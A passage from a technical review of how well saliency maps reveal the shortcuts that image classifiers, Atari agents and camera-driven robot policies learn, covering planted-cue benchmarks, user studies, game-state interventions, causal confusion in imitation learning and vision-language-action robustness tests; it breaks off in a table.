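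Most methods scored worse on smoothed noise than on independent noise. With smoothed noise, an edge detector beat nearly every attribution method on the task with moving figures and the task with matching figures, although the networks were at least 99 per cent accurate on both. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, designed partly to solve the suppressor problem, did well when the figures stayed in place but worse when they moved. No method was best across all the tasks and networks.

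These scores are weak evidence that the maps misrepresented what the networks relied on. Clark and colleagues derived the correct region from how they generated the images, and did not intervene on the trained networks to see which pixels mattered. If a network does subtract the background, a faithful map should mark some of the background, which would lower its score. The edge detector also had an advantage in the moving-figure task, because the figures had to stand out strongly before the networks could learn the task. Clark and colleagues accept that a benchmark like theirs may be "too strict" and lead people to reject a useful method.

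The image classifiers in SMERF, XAI-TRIS and Zhou and colleagues' study were all convolutional networks or simpler models, so the scores from these tests do not apply directly to vision-language-action models built on transformers.

### Showing maps to people

A saliency map that contains the right information is useful only if someone notices that information. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* tested this with a shortcut planted in video games. The experimenters encoded a strong agent's preferred action at each moment as a row of "hint pixels" at the top of the frame. One group of new agents learned to imitate the strong agent from these frames. A control group learned from frames with random hint pixels, so it had to use the game itself. After three million frames, both groups played at or above human level, and the experimenters could not tell them apart by watching them play.

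The blur-based maps did show a difference in all three games tested. The score of a location $p$ in frame $I$ is

$$S_p=\tfrac12\big\lVert \pi_u(I)-\pi_u(I'_p)\big\rVert^2,$$

where $I'_p$ is the frame blurred around $p$ and $\pi_u$ is the list of action scores before the softmax. The experimenters chose these scores because they gave sharper maps than the action probabilities. As with any map of pre-softmax scores, the map can therefore change while the agent's behaviour stays the same.

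In a later survey, 31 students watched videos of a hint-trained agent and a control agent playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them, and said which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Videos only | Videos with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Hint-trained agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

With the maps, about two thirds also identified the hint pixels as what the hint-trained agent mainly used. The maps appear to have helped, although 13 of the 31 students still did not pick the control agent. The conditions were also favourable, because the students compared two agents side by side and the cue was a row of dots that does not belong in the game. Everyone saw the maps second, so some of the improvement may have come from the second viewing.

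The paper reports no test in which the experimenters removed or changed the hints to see whether the agent played much worse. In some frames the map marked both the hints and the ball, and only such a test would show how well the agent could play from the ball alone.

In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 participants to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs with a model's predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model for sale. With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 2 for a model that relied on backgrounds and 4 for a normal model. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the maps for the model that relied on backgrounds marked an unexpected part of the image, but some recommended it anyway. Participants more firmly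 rejected a model trained on wrong labels, mainly because its predictions were wrong.

Even exact information about a model can be hard to use. Adebayo and colleagues cite an experiment in which people struggled to find mistakes in a linear model's house-price predictions when they could see the model's coefficients. They also cite a study in which LRP maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but gave them limited help in predicting its output on new images.

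### When the user does not suspect the cue

In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues distinguished between confirming a suspected problem and discovering an unknown one. They trained models to estimate age groups from hand X-rays and planted one of three cues in every image of the pre-puberty group: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They repeated this with knee X-rays and dog photographs.

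An engineer who suspects the model relies on the tag can compute a saliency map for an image that contains it. The table shows the similarity (SSIM) between such maps for the hand X-rays and an ideal map that marks only the cue.

| Method | Tag, model uses it | Tag, model ignores it | Blur, model uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
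| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

The maps marked the tag when the model used it, but often also when the model ignored it, so an engineer who saw a bright tag could reject a sound model. The methods did much worse on the blur, though the size of this gap is uncertain because an appendix to the paper lists scores of 0.49 to 0.92 for the blur models without defining the measure. SSIM scores can also be hard to interpret. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) applied the same comparison to artificial maps of simple shapes, and maps of pure noise scored 0.965 out of 1.

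An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may only look at X-rays without one, so the faulty model's maps can't highlight it. On those images, the faulty and normal models' maps were only weakly similar for three of the four methods, with SSIM scores between 0.35 and 0.39. But an engineer normally has just one model and cannot tell whether an odd map reflects a hidden cue or ordinary variation between training runs.

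Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog classifiers, after warning only some of them about possible spurious cues. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants saw SmoothGrad maps, influential training images, TCAV scores or no explanation. TCAV measures how sensitive a model is to a concept the user supplies, such as "hospital tag".

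Without a warning, the median recommendation for the faulty model was 4 out of 5 with no explanation and 3 with any of the explanations. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. With a warning, the median fell to 2 for TCAV and stayed at 3 for SmoothGrad. TCAV has this advantage only if the user already has a cue in mind, because someone has to choose the concept to test.

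Cardozo and colleagues argue that saliency maps contain more information than people can see. For each planted cue, they used images of simple shapes to train 100 models that relied on the cue and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier to tell which kind of model a single map came from, and tested it on maps from models it had not seen. With maps made by integrated gradients, the classifier was right 72 to 83 per cent of the time on one dataset and at least 98 per cent on the other, against 50 per cent for guessing. On the second dataset, it succeeded even with images that contained no cue and came from unrelated classes, in which a person would see nothing wrong.

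This shows that reliance on a cue leaves traces in the maps, but it does not give the engineer a way to find an unknown cue. The classifier learned from 70 models that used the cue and 70 that did not, and assembling such a collection requires already knowing the cue.

### Cues that are spread over the image

Most planted cues are small or confined to a known region, and many are easy to see, but the cues that models pick up by accident are often different. Adebayo and colleagues cite a hip-fracture detector that relied on which scanner had taken the image. Dammu and Shah (2023), in *Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts*, describe classifiers that seem to recognise a racquet by the tennis court, a train by the tracks and a boatman by the water. For a robot, the cue might be the light in the room, the texture of the counter or the angle of the camera.

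Lighting shows why a map may fail to reveal such a cue. Suppose that in every morning demonstration the cup stood on the right, and in every evening one it stood on the left. A policy could then steer by the average brightness of the image's $N$ pixels,

$$f(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N x_i .$$

The gradient is $1/N$ at every pixel, so its map is uniform. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives each pixel the score $x_i/N$, and integrated gradients with a black baseline give the same result. If the white cup has a brightness of 0.9 and the counter 0.3, each cup pixel scores three times as much as a counter pixel. The map suggests that the policy relies on the cup, but the policy uses only the mean brightness of the image and would reach for the wrong side if someone switched on a lamp. A heatmap can show which pixels are influential, but not whether their colour, shape or brightness matters.

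The usual scores cannot detect this failure, because the correct region is the whole image and every map places 100 per cent of its total inside it. Benchmarks that need a bounded region therefore tend to leave out the cues that are hardest to show on a map, which makes attribution methods look better than they would in practice. The user studies probably have the same bias, since a row of strange dots is easier to notice than a change in the light. Planted cues also usually predict the label almost perfectly, whereas accidental cues may be only partly reliable, so a model may combine accidental cues with genuine evidence, as in SMERF's harder rules.

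These tests can also make saliency maps look less useful than they are. A tennis court is large enough for even a coarse Grad-CAM map to mark, and an engineer who knows the training data may recognise it as a problem sooner than a survey participant would. Strict scoring also penalises maps for faint noise that a person would ignore. For cues like lighting and camera angle, though, the tests clearly overstate how well the methods work, because a method that finds a planted watermark may still miss these cues. A method that misses the watermark is unlikely to do better with them.

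## Experiments on game-playing agents

Researchers who study game-playing agents seldom know in advance which cue an agent relies on. They watch it play with a saliency map laid over the screen and infer its strategy from the highlighted areas. These inferences are easier to test in a game than in a collection of photographs, because a program sets the position of every object. An experimenter can move one object and check whether the agent's behavior still fits the inferred strategy.

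### What researchers inferred from maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed how researchers used saliency maps of agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Among 90 papers, they found 11 that drew conclusions about behaviour from the maps, with 46 separate claims between them. In all 46, the researchers took the bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of what the agent was doing. The researchers included a further experiment for only three of the 46 claims.

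Two of those three experiments changed the scene. An agent playing Ms. Pac-Man seemed to have memorised its route, so the researchers put an extra pellet next to a familiar path. The agent went past without eating it. Another agent cleared a triangular formation in Space Invaders by shooting from the far left. When the researchers inverted the triangle, the agent still shot from the left and failed to clear the ships.

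Some other claims would be hard to test. One paper reported that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Another described an agent in a racing game as celebrating early, because its saliency map highlighted the countdown shortly before it reached the target. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what observation could disprove a claim about "misunderstanding".

### Turning a story into a test

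They recommend writing every such claim in the same form:

$$\{\text{concept } X\}\text{ is salient}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{agent has learned }\{\text{representation } R\}\text{, resulting in }\{\text{behaviour } B\}.$$

The next step is to make a change to the game whose effect on the map can be predicted from the claim. The game has a state $s$, which includes the positions of the objects and the score. It draws the image $x=F(s)$, and the agent chooses its action from $x$. Occlusion and blurring alter $x$ directly, which usually produces an image the game could never draw. Atrey and colleagues instead change $s$ to a new state $s'$ and let the game draw $F(s')$. In the kitchen, this would mean sliding the bowl along the counter instead of pasting a grey square over it.

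They distinguish three classes of intervention:

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept being studied | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | change | same | same | adding noise too faint for people to see |
| Semantics-preserving | change | changes | same | mirroring the scene |
| Fat-hand | change | changes | changes | moving the player somewhere else |

In causal modelling, a "fat-hand" manipulation is a clumsy one that also alters something the experimenter meant to leave alone. How a manipulation is classified depends on the claim being tested. For example, moving a wall of bricks sideways preserves the concept "a gap in the wall" but alters "a gap on the right".

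Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets experimenters set the game's state. They trained agents with A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and computed gradient maps, blur-based maps and object-based maps, which are made by covering whole objects with the background colour. They measured an object's saliency by averaging the scores in a box around it.

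### The Breakout tunnel

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Good players dig a tunnel through the wall so the ball gets behind it and removes many bricks from above. Researchers had often described agents as learning this strategy, and the saliency map for Atrey and colleagues' agent was bright around the tunnel. Their version of the claim was that the bricks are salient because the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and moves the paddle to send the ball there.

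If the agent relies on the tunnel, the bright area on the saliency map should follow the tunnel when the bricks move. But the saliency on the tunnel weakened when the researchers shifted the bricks to the left and grew stronger when they shifted them to the right. The paddle was on the right, which might have explained the difference, so they also moved the paddle and the ball to the far left. The expected pattern still did not appear, even when they mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together, which kept their relative positions.

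These results refute the claim that the saliency comes from the tunnel itself, or from where the tunnel is relative to the ball and paddle. The agent may still aim at tunnels, since the experiment measured saliency and not where the agent sent the ball. It may have learned to aim at a tunnel only on the side where it usually digs one. In that case, a faithful map should be dimmer when the tunnel is elsewhere, and the mistake was in how broadly people interpreted the map. Testing this would require counting how often the agent hits the tunnel in each position.

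### The Amidar score display

In Amidar, the player tries to walk through every passage on a board without touching an enemy. The saliency maps nearly always marked the player, but they often marked the displayed score just as strongly. Amidar is deterministic, so an agent could in principle use the score to track how far the game has progressed and choose its next move. Atrey and colleagues tested the claim that the agent had learned to use the score as a guide to the board and therefore followed similar paths in each game.

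They falsified the display in four ways and followed play for 1,000 time steps, averaging over 50 samples. At each step they calculated how far the agent's reward and the saliency of the display differed from their values in an undisturbed game. The table gives the correlations between these two differences.

| What the display showed | Object-based maps | Blur-based maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 |
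| A random number from 1 to 200, changed every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 |
| One number from 0 to 200 for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 |
| 3,000 at the start, then falling by 1 to 20 per step | 0.119 | −0.09 |

All four interventions changed how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early. The resets and random numbers clearly made it play worse. However, the saliency of the display followed nearly the same course as in the undisturbed game.

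Even the highest correlation in the table, 0.274, means that one difference accounts for less than 8 per cent of the variation in the other. The paper's main text calls the object-based correlations insignificant for all but one intervention, but its appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. Those p-values fit a calculation that treats the 1,000 steps as independent, but successive steps in a game depend on each other. Some of the correlation may also come from how the researchers handled early deaths. When an agent died early, they held its reward at the last value and set the saliency to zero, which could lower both together.

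The map correctly showed that the agent used the score display, since falsifying the score made the agent play worse. But the attempt to judge the agent's behaviour from the strength of the saliency failed. The bowl policy shows why. Its gradient map is equally bright whether the bowl is in its usual place or has been moved, but the gripper finds the cup only if the bowl hasn't moved.

Reward also depends on a long series of actions, whereas a saliency map describes the model's output at one moment. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) similarly found that, for robot policies, rankings based on immediate changes in action predicted task outcomes less well than rankings based on re-running the whole task.

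The experiment supports only part of the original claim. If the agent had used the exact score to look up its next move, freezing the display should have hurt its performance at least as much as randomizing it. Irregular changes were especially harmful, so the agent may have been responding to sudden jumps in the number. In that case, it did depend on the score but got little information about the board from it.

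A saliency map may also mark a score display because it helps an agent predict reward, even if it has no effect on the choice of action. Suppose an agent's q-values are 12 for moving left and 10 for moving right, and hiding the score lowers them to 7 and 5. A map of the q-value for "left" will mark the score, although the agent still prefers left by the same margin. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* therefore tested separately how well maps identify what affects the value of a situation and what affects the advantage of the chosen action. SARFA, a method that isolates the effect on the chosen action, did not mark the score in any map the researchers examined, while the other methods regularly did. SARFA performed best on the tests of the chosen action, and occlusion performed best on the tests of the situation's value, but no method did well on every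 version of the test. These tests measure influence on the agent's output, but they alter pixels rather than the state of the game.

### The Amidar enemies

Atrey and colleagues had the impression from watching the maps that enemies became more salient as they approached the player. This suggested that the agent avoided nearby enemies because it had learned to recognise them.

They first recorded 1,000 frames of ordinary play and compared each enemy's saliency with its distance from the player. Then they moved salient enemies closer or further away and measured the saliency again. For object-based maps, they found no consistent relationship between saliency and distance in ordinary play and almost none after the interventions, where all correlations were between -0.07 and 0.07.

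The results for blur-based maps, which are in the appendix, are more instructive. A negative correlation means that closer enemies were more salient.

| Enemy | Ordinary play | After moving the enemy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| 2 | −0.19 | 0.13 |
| 3 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| 4 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| 5 | −0.22 | 0.03 |

In these maps, the impression held during ordinary play, since every enemy was somewhat more salient when it was close. But for four of the five enemies, the link disappeared or reversed when the researchers set the distance themselves. Something else must have varied with distance during play, perhaps the part of the board where the player and the enemies tended to meet. A weak link remained only for enemy 1 (p = 0.01), which also provided the most data.

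The interventions undermine saliency as evidence that the agent recognises nearby enemies, but they do not show whether it does. Testing that would require putting an enemy in the agent's path and seeing whether it turns away.

### How far the three cases reach

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses about an agent but not for explaining its behaviour. Their three counterexamples show that a natural reading of a map can be wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how many of the 46 published claims are wrong, because the researchers picked their cases by looking for atypical, interesting or popular patterns. They used only two games, one network architecture and one learning algorithm, and describe the choice of model as arbitrary, since they mainly wanted to demonstrate a method. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining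 Atari Agents* adds that people still have to inspect maps by eye to form and check the hypotheses.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

A later case is closer to the kitchen robot, because two objects normally move together. In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so an agent can estimate the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that maps of a high-scoring agent marked the ball and both paddles, which suggested sensible play. When they made the opponent invisible, the agent couldn't catch the ball.

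Hiding the opponent is a removal test, and a missing paddle might confuse an agent for other reasons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the game that keeps everything visible and breaks only the link between the opponent and the ball. The modified game reads the ball's horizontal speed from the console's memory and, whenever the ball is heading for the agent, overwrites the opponent's vertical position with its previous value, so the opponent stands still. This makes the game no harder, yet the agents' performance drops. The saliency map had marked the right objects but did not show that the agent was using the opponent to locate the ball.

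Blüml and colleagues built more than 200 such variations for over 33 games. They tested agents and about 130 people on one variation of each of 15 games. Most of these variations made the game simpler, such as by keeping the cars still in a road-crossing game. People improved on 13 of the 15, while IMPALA, one of the strongest kinds of agent tested, lost more than half its performance on 10. The human results make it unlikely that the variations were simply harder. But a road full of stationary cars is unlike anything in the agents' training, so a lower score doesn't by itself show that an agent relied on a particular shortcut. The Pong result is more informative because the change altered one suspected cue. Neither experiment tested whether saliency maps could have predicted the failures.

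### Saliency over the course of training

Other researchers measure saliency over many frames and training stages instead of inspecting single frames. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) followed six training runs in Breakout and measured how much relevance LRP maps gave to the ball, the paddle and the tunnel compared with an average pixel. The maps first emphasised the ball, then the paddle, and finally the corners where the agent dug tunnels. The researchers interpreted this as the agent developing a strategy, but they did not move a tunnel to test it. They did test an image classifier whose maps marked a source tag on photographs of horses. Cutting out the tag weakened the classification, and adding it to a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

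Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, trained 540 agents on six games and compared their blur-based saliency maps with a model of where expert players look. The average correlation rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 afterwards, and it closely followed the agents' scores. This suggests the maps became more plausible, but it does not establish that the agents had begun to use what people use, because many things change steadily while an agent improves. Guo and colleagues recommend treating the maps as a source of hypotheses to test by manipulating the game.

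The most thorough study of this kind includes some of those tests. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compute the saliency of each object $o$ as

$$h(o)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\;\sum_{p\in P_o(x)}S_p(x),$$

where $X$ is a fixed set of 50 inputs, $P_o(x)$ contains the pixels that belong to the object, and $S_p(x)$ is the saliency of pixel $p$. Because the inputs stay the same, any change in $h$ during training must come from the network's weights.

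Researchers trained ten Breakout agents with each of four algorithms. Early in training, all the agents' saliency maps shifted towards the ball and the paddle, before the scores had noticeably improved. Later, the bricks received about 60 per cent of the saliency for DQN and QR-DQN, which learn from a store of past experience, but only about 20 per cent for A2C and PPO, which learn from recent play.

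Beylier and colleagues state that these profiles alone cannot establish what a policy uses, so they changed the colour of the bricks and measured the relative change in reward,

$$\Delta r=\frac{r_{\text{altered}}-r_{\text{original}}}{r_{\text{original}}}.$$

$\Delta r$ approached −1, an almost complete failure, for DQN and QR-DQN, but stayed near 0 for A2C and PPO. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks had little effect on any agent. Recolouring tests causal influence, and the maps predicted the results. But it is what Atrey and colleagues call a distortion, because it leaves the game state unchanged. It shows that the agents depend on how the bricks look, but does not show whether they use the bricks to aim.

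The exact percentages are less reliable than the contrast between algorithms. The main maps in the Atari experiments come from a version of LRP that passes back only positive contributions, a kind that Sixt and colleagues found to be insensitive to a network's last layers. Object size also affects the percentages. In a custom version of Pong, doubling the size of the ball gave it a much larger share of the saliency before the agent had learned anything. When Beylier and colleagues repeated the Breakout analysis with gradients, SmoothGrad and blur-based maps, the shares changed, but the maps for DQN and QR-DQN still strongly emphasized the bricks.

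Beylier and colleagues also studied a simulated human arm that learns to press coloured buttons using vision and signals from its joints. When the buttons were always in the same places, the maps showed more saliency on the joint signals than on vision. Agents trained with moving buttons had more saliency on the buttons, though the difference was not conclusive with gradient maps. Beylier and colleagues suggest that the agents trained with fixed buttons had overfitted to the joint signals, which were enough to find a button that never moved. But this comparison is between agents with different training. A direct test of the explanation would be to move the buttons for an agent trained with fixed ones and see where it reached.

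## Why camera-driven robots learn coincidental cues

In the kitchen example, a single bowl misled the robot. A real camera image contains thousands of details that could do the same, and some of them will correlate with the right action by chance.

### How many cues match by chance

Take a robot with three cameras, each producing an image of 16 by 16 patches, as in the tests of $\pi_{0.5}$ in *Embodied Interpretability*. That makes 768 patches. Suppose that each patch carries one yes-or-no cue that has nothing to do with the task, such as whether the patch is brighter than usual, and that each cue is as random as a coin toss. In every demonstration the person reaches either left or right. One cue matches all $N$ choices with probability $2^{-N}$, so the expected number of matches among $K$ cues is

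$$\frac{K}{2^{N}}.$$

After 10 demonstrations this is $768/1024=0.75$. But a patch has colours, edges and textures as well as brightness. With 100 cues per patch, about 75 of the 76,800 cues would match every choice, and a policy could imitate the person perfectly by following any of them. Another 10 demonstrations would reduce the expected number to about 0.07.

A network can also combine cues. The 76,800 cues form nearly 3 billion pairs, and each pair gives a rule of the form "reach left if these two cues agree". About 2,800 of those rules would still fit after 20 demonstrations. If cues really were independent coin tosses, each extra demonstration would halve that number, so a modest amount of data, about 40 demonstrations, would rule out nearly all of them.

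The frames within a demonstration are not independent. Ten demonstrations of 500 frames each give 5,000 training examples, but if the light stays the same throughout each demonstration, they contain only ten independent samples of the lighting. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) measured the visual diversity of robot datasets using only the first frame of each episode, because later frames typically vary so little.

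Second, some coincidences are systematic. A cue that agrees with the right choice with probability $q$ will agree in all $N$ demonstrations with probability $q^N$. Over 20 demonstrations, that probability is about one in a million for a coin toss, but 36 per cent for a cue that agrees 95 per cent of the time. If the same lamp stands on the same side of the same table whenever the person reaches left, $q$ is 1 and no number of demonstrations will rule the lamp out as a cue.

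Large datasets can contain systematic coincidences too. Open X-Embodiment, a collection widely used to train general-purpose robot policies, has more than a million episodes, but they come from many separate projects, each with its own rooms, cameras and tasks. The background can therefore reveal which project an episode belongs to, and so which tasks are likely. Xing and colleagues put a number on this for two equally large sub-datasets that share no camera viewpoints and no object positions. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each determines the other), the association between viewpoint and position is

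$$\bar I=\frac{4}{C+4},$$

where $C$ adds up the variety of viewpoints and positions within the sub-datasets, measured in bits. With one viewpoint and one position in each, $C=0$ and the association is 1. With four equally likely viewpoints and four positions in each, $C=8$ and it falls to one third. But the viewpoint still reveals which four positions are possible. To break that link, somebody has to record the same positions from both sets of viewpoints.

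Xing and colleagues also produced the failure on a real robot. They fine-tuned $\pi_0$, a vision-language-action model, on one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When they gave it the second instruction with the camera at viewpoint A, it carried out the first instruction, because it had learned to choose its task from the camera's viewpoint.

*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) concludes that learning directly from raw observations takes a very large amount of diverse data, which takes a lot of effort when people have to supply it. The alternatives it reviews, such as giving the robot a list of relevant features, need less data but more human effort in other forms.

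### Why training error does not reveal the problem

Dai and colleagues use a linear model to show when a robot's learned weights can differ from the demonstrator's. Stack the robot's states and images into a matrix $[X\,Y]$ with one row per frame, and the demonstrated actions into a matrix $U$. If the person acts without error according to the weights $W^*$, then $U=[X\,Y]W^*$. Now let $V$ be any weights for which $[X\,Y]V=0$. Then

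$$[X\,Y](W^*+V)=[X\,Y]W^*=U,$$

so the weights $\hat W=W^*+V$ reproduce every action exactly. Training error is zero for both sets of weights. So is the error on held-out demonstrations from the same kitchen, as long as the same relations hold there. The two policies act differently only in a scene where the inputs multiplied by $V$ no longer give zero.

In the cup-and-bowl example, each row is $(c,b,1)$, where the 1 allows for a constant. The person's weights are $(1,0,0)$. Because $b=c-10$ in every demonstration, we can take $V=(-1,1,10)$. Adding $V$ to the person's weights gives $(0,1,10)$, the bowl policy. Adding half of $V$ instead gives a policy that averages the person's policy and the bowl policy. If somebody slides the bowl 8 centimetres along the counter, the bowl policy misses the cup by 8 centimetres and the averaging policy misses it by 4.

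A linear fit may well use the average of the cup's and the bowl's positions. Dai and colleagues' solution uses the pseudo-inverse, which gives the smallest weights that fit. When each position is measured from its own mean, the two inputs are identical, and the smallest weights that fit are one half on each. So a policy can depend on a coincidental cue while still using the real one.

Dai and colleagues state their result for any correlation between inputs, but their argument holds only for an exact linear relation. If the bowl's distance from the cup varied even slightly, and the demonstrations contained no errors, only the true weights would fit exactly. With camera images, though, exact relations are unavoidable whenever there are more pixel values than frames. For a linear policy with 10,000 pixel values and 5,000 frames, $V$ can point in at least 5,000 independent directions. When the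 demonstrations are noisy, a nearly exact relation is almost as bad, because small errors in the person's movements can hide the difference between the cues.

Their own formulas don't support their further claim that the data needed grows exponentially with the number of features. With $d$ independent features, $N$ samples, action noise of variance $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ and features of variance $\sigma_\phi^2$, the squared errors of the weights for one action add up to about $d\,\sigma_\epsilon^2/(N\sigma_\phi^2)$, so twice as many features need about twice as much data.

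### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known account of causal confusion. It describes a thought experiment in which two networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the windscreen and the dashboard, where an indicator lights up as soon as the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Because the indicator predicts braking so well, the first network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the car brakes, so a network that relies on the light never starts braking. The second network drives better despite having less information, because it has to learn to brake in response to what is on the road, such as a pedestrian.

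They tested this idea on five simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill (MountainCar), controlling a one-legged robot (Hopper), and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, they trained two policies with the same architecture on the same demonstrations. One policy also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a symbol drawn on the screen. That policy either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the other or never caught up. In Pong, it predicted the expert's held-out actions better than the other policy did, but scored lower when it played.

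An earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game compared policies with and without a record of the car's recent path.

| | Validation perplexity (lower is better) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The collision counts varied a lot between runs, but the distances leave little doubt about which policy drove better. A developer choosing by validation score would have picked the worse policy.

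Statistics computed from the demonstrations cannot reliably separate causes from coincidences. In MountainCar, two inputs determine the expert's action, and they carry 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about it. The previous action carries 0.65 bits, so ranking inputs by how well they predict the action would put it above one of the true causes. De Haan and colleagues also tried a standard test for causes, which measures how much information an input adds once the previous state and action are known. Each of the three inputs added less than 0.03 bits, because the past already determines them almost completely.

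Their remedy starts with a single network trained to act on any subset of its inputs. During training, they switch inputs off at random, and the network receives a list of which ones are off. They then intervene, either by letting the robot try different subsets and recording the total reward for each run, or by asking the expert what to do in situations where different subsets lead to the most different actions. In MountainCar and Hopper, tens of trial runs were enough to identify the true causes. In Pong and UpNDown, trial runs raised the reward to the level of a comparable policy trained without the symbol.

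The remedy needs inputs that each represent one thing. For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues first compressed every frame into 30 or 50 numbers meant to capture separate aspects of the picture. When they mixed MountainCar's inputs together, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. Expert queries also didn't work on the Atari games. They left extending the method to realistic scenes for future work, and trial runs with bad policies are riskier on a real robot than in a game.

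### Copying the previous action

A policy trained to imitate people can easily learn to rely on the previous action, because people's movements are smooth. A car waiting at a red light stays still for hundreds of frames and then moves off. A policy that always repeats the last action predicts every frame correctly except the one where the car moves off, but a car driven by that policy would never start. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) gives two conditions for this "copycat" problem: the successive actions of the expert being imitated must be strongly correlated, and the policy must be able to recover past actions from its input.

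A policy can copy past actions even when they are left out of its input, because two successive frames can reveal how the camera moved between them, and so what the driver was doing. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) reports that policies commonly learn to do this, and that some copy even when the history improves their performance overall. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) gives the example of a car that meets a pedestrian. The expert brakes at once, while the copycat policy continues as before and brakes late or not at all.

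*Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes one remedy for driving policies, which is to hide the record of past positions in half of the training examples. De Haan and colleagues tried a similar technique, randomly hiding inputs during training, and found that it helped on some tasks but much less than targeted interventions did. A survey, *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), advises developers to add history only when a task needs it.

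Some tasks do need past frames, and copying is not inevitable. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) tested a policy with a video memory by editing the past video while keeping the current image and instruction fixed. Hiding past frames caused failures specifically when they contained information the policy needed for its current decision. When the edited video showed an object in a different place, the policy acted on the new location.

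### When the robot acts on its own mistakes

A policy that copies or follows the bowl does well on recordings because the expert keeps every scene normal. Once the policy is in control, its actions determine what it sees next, and a mistake can lead to a situation no demonstration covers.

Suppose a policy makes a mistake in 1 per cent of familiar situations, and a task takes 100 steps. On recorded demonstrations, it makes one mistake on average. Now suppose that the first mistake takes the robot somewhere unfamiliar and that every later step is wrong too. With an error rate of $\epsilon$ and $T$ steps, the expected number of wrong steps is

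$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[1-(1-\epsilon)^t\big],$$

which is about 37 for these numbers. The chance of finishing without any mistake is $0.99^{100}$, or 37 per cent. This is a pessimistic case, since real policies can often recover from small errors, but it explains how a policy with 99 per cent accuracy can fail most of the time.

The problem gets worse when the robot's own actions affect the coincidental cue. If the gripper brushes the bowl and pushes it 2 centimetres to the right, the bowl policy moves its target by the same amount and may push the bowl again. The cup policy is unaffected. In the brake light example, the indicator stays off when the car fails to brake, which reinforces the decision not to brake.

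The DAgger method deals with unfamiliar situations by letting the policy act, then asking the expert what it should have done in the situations it reached. The expert brakes for the pedestrian even when the light is off, so this eventually breaks false associations, but it can be slow. When de Haan and colleagues included the previous action in the input, DAgger needed hundreds of expert answers to do well on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper.

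### Vision-language-action models

Much larger policies have these problems too. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies trained on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated household tasks, by changing one aspect of the tasks at a time. The table gives the percentage of tasks that three of these policies completed.

| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | $\pi_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
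| None | 76.5 | 97.1 | 94.2 |
| Camera viewpoint | 1.1 | 59.7 | 15.8 |
| Robot's starting pose | 4.1 | 37.2 | 6.6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 26.8 | 81.5 | 61.0 |
| Lighting | 4.4 | 85.8 | 79.6 |
| Background | 25.3 | 92.4 | 78.5 |
| Image noise | 19.3 | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| Objects added or moved | 31.6 | 77.1 | 70.4 |
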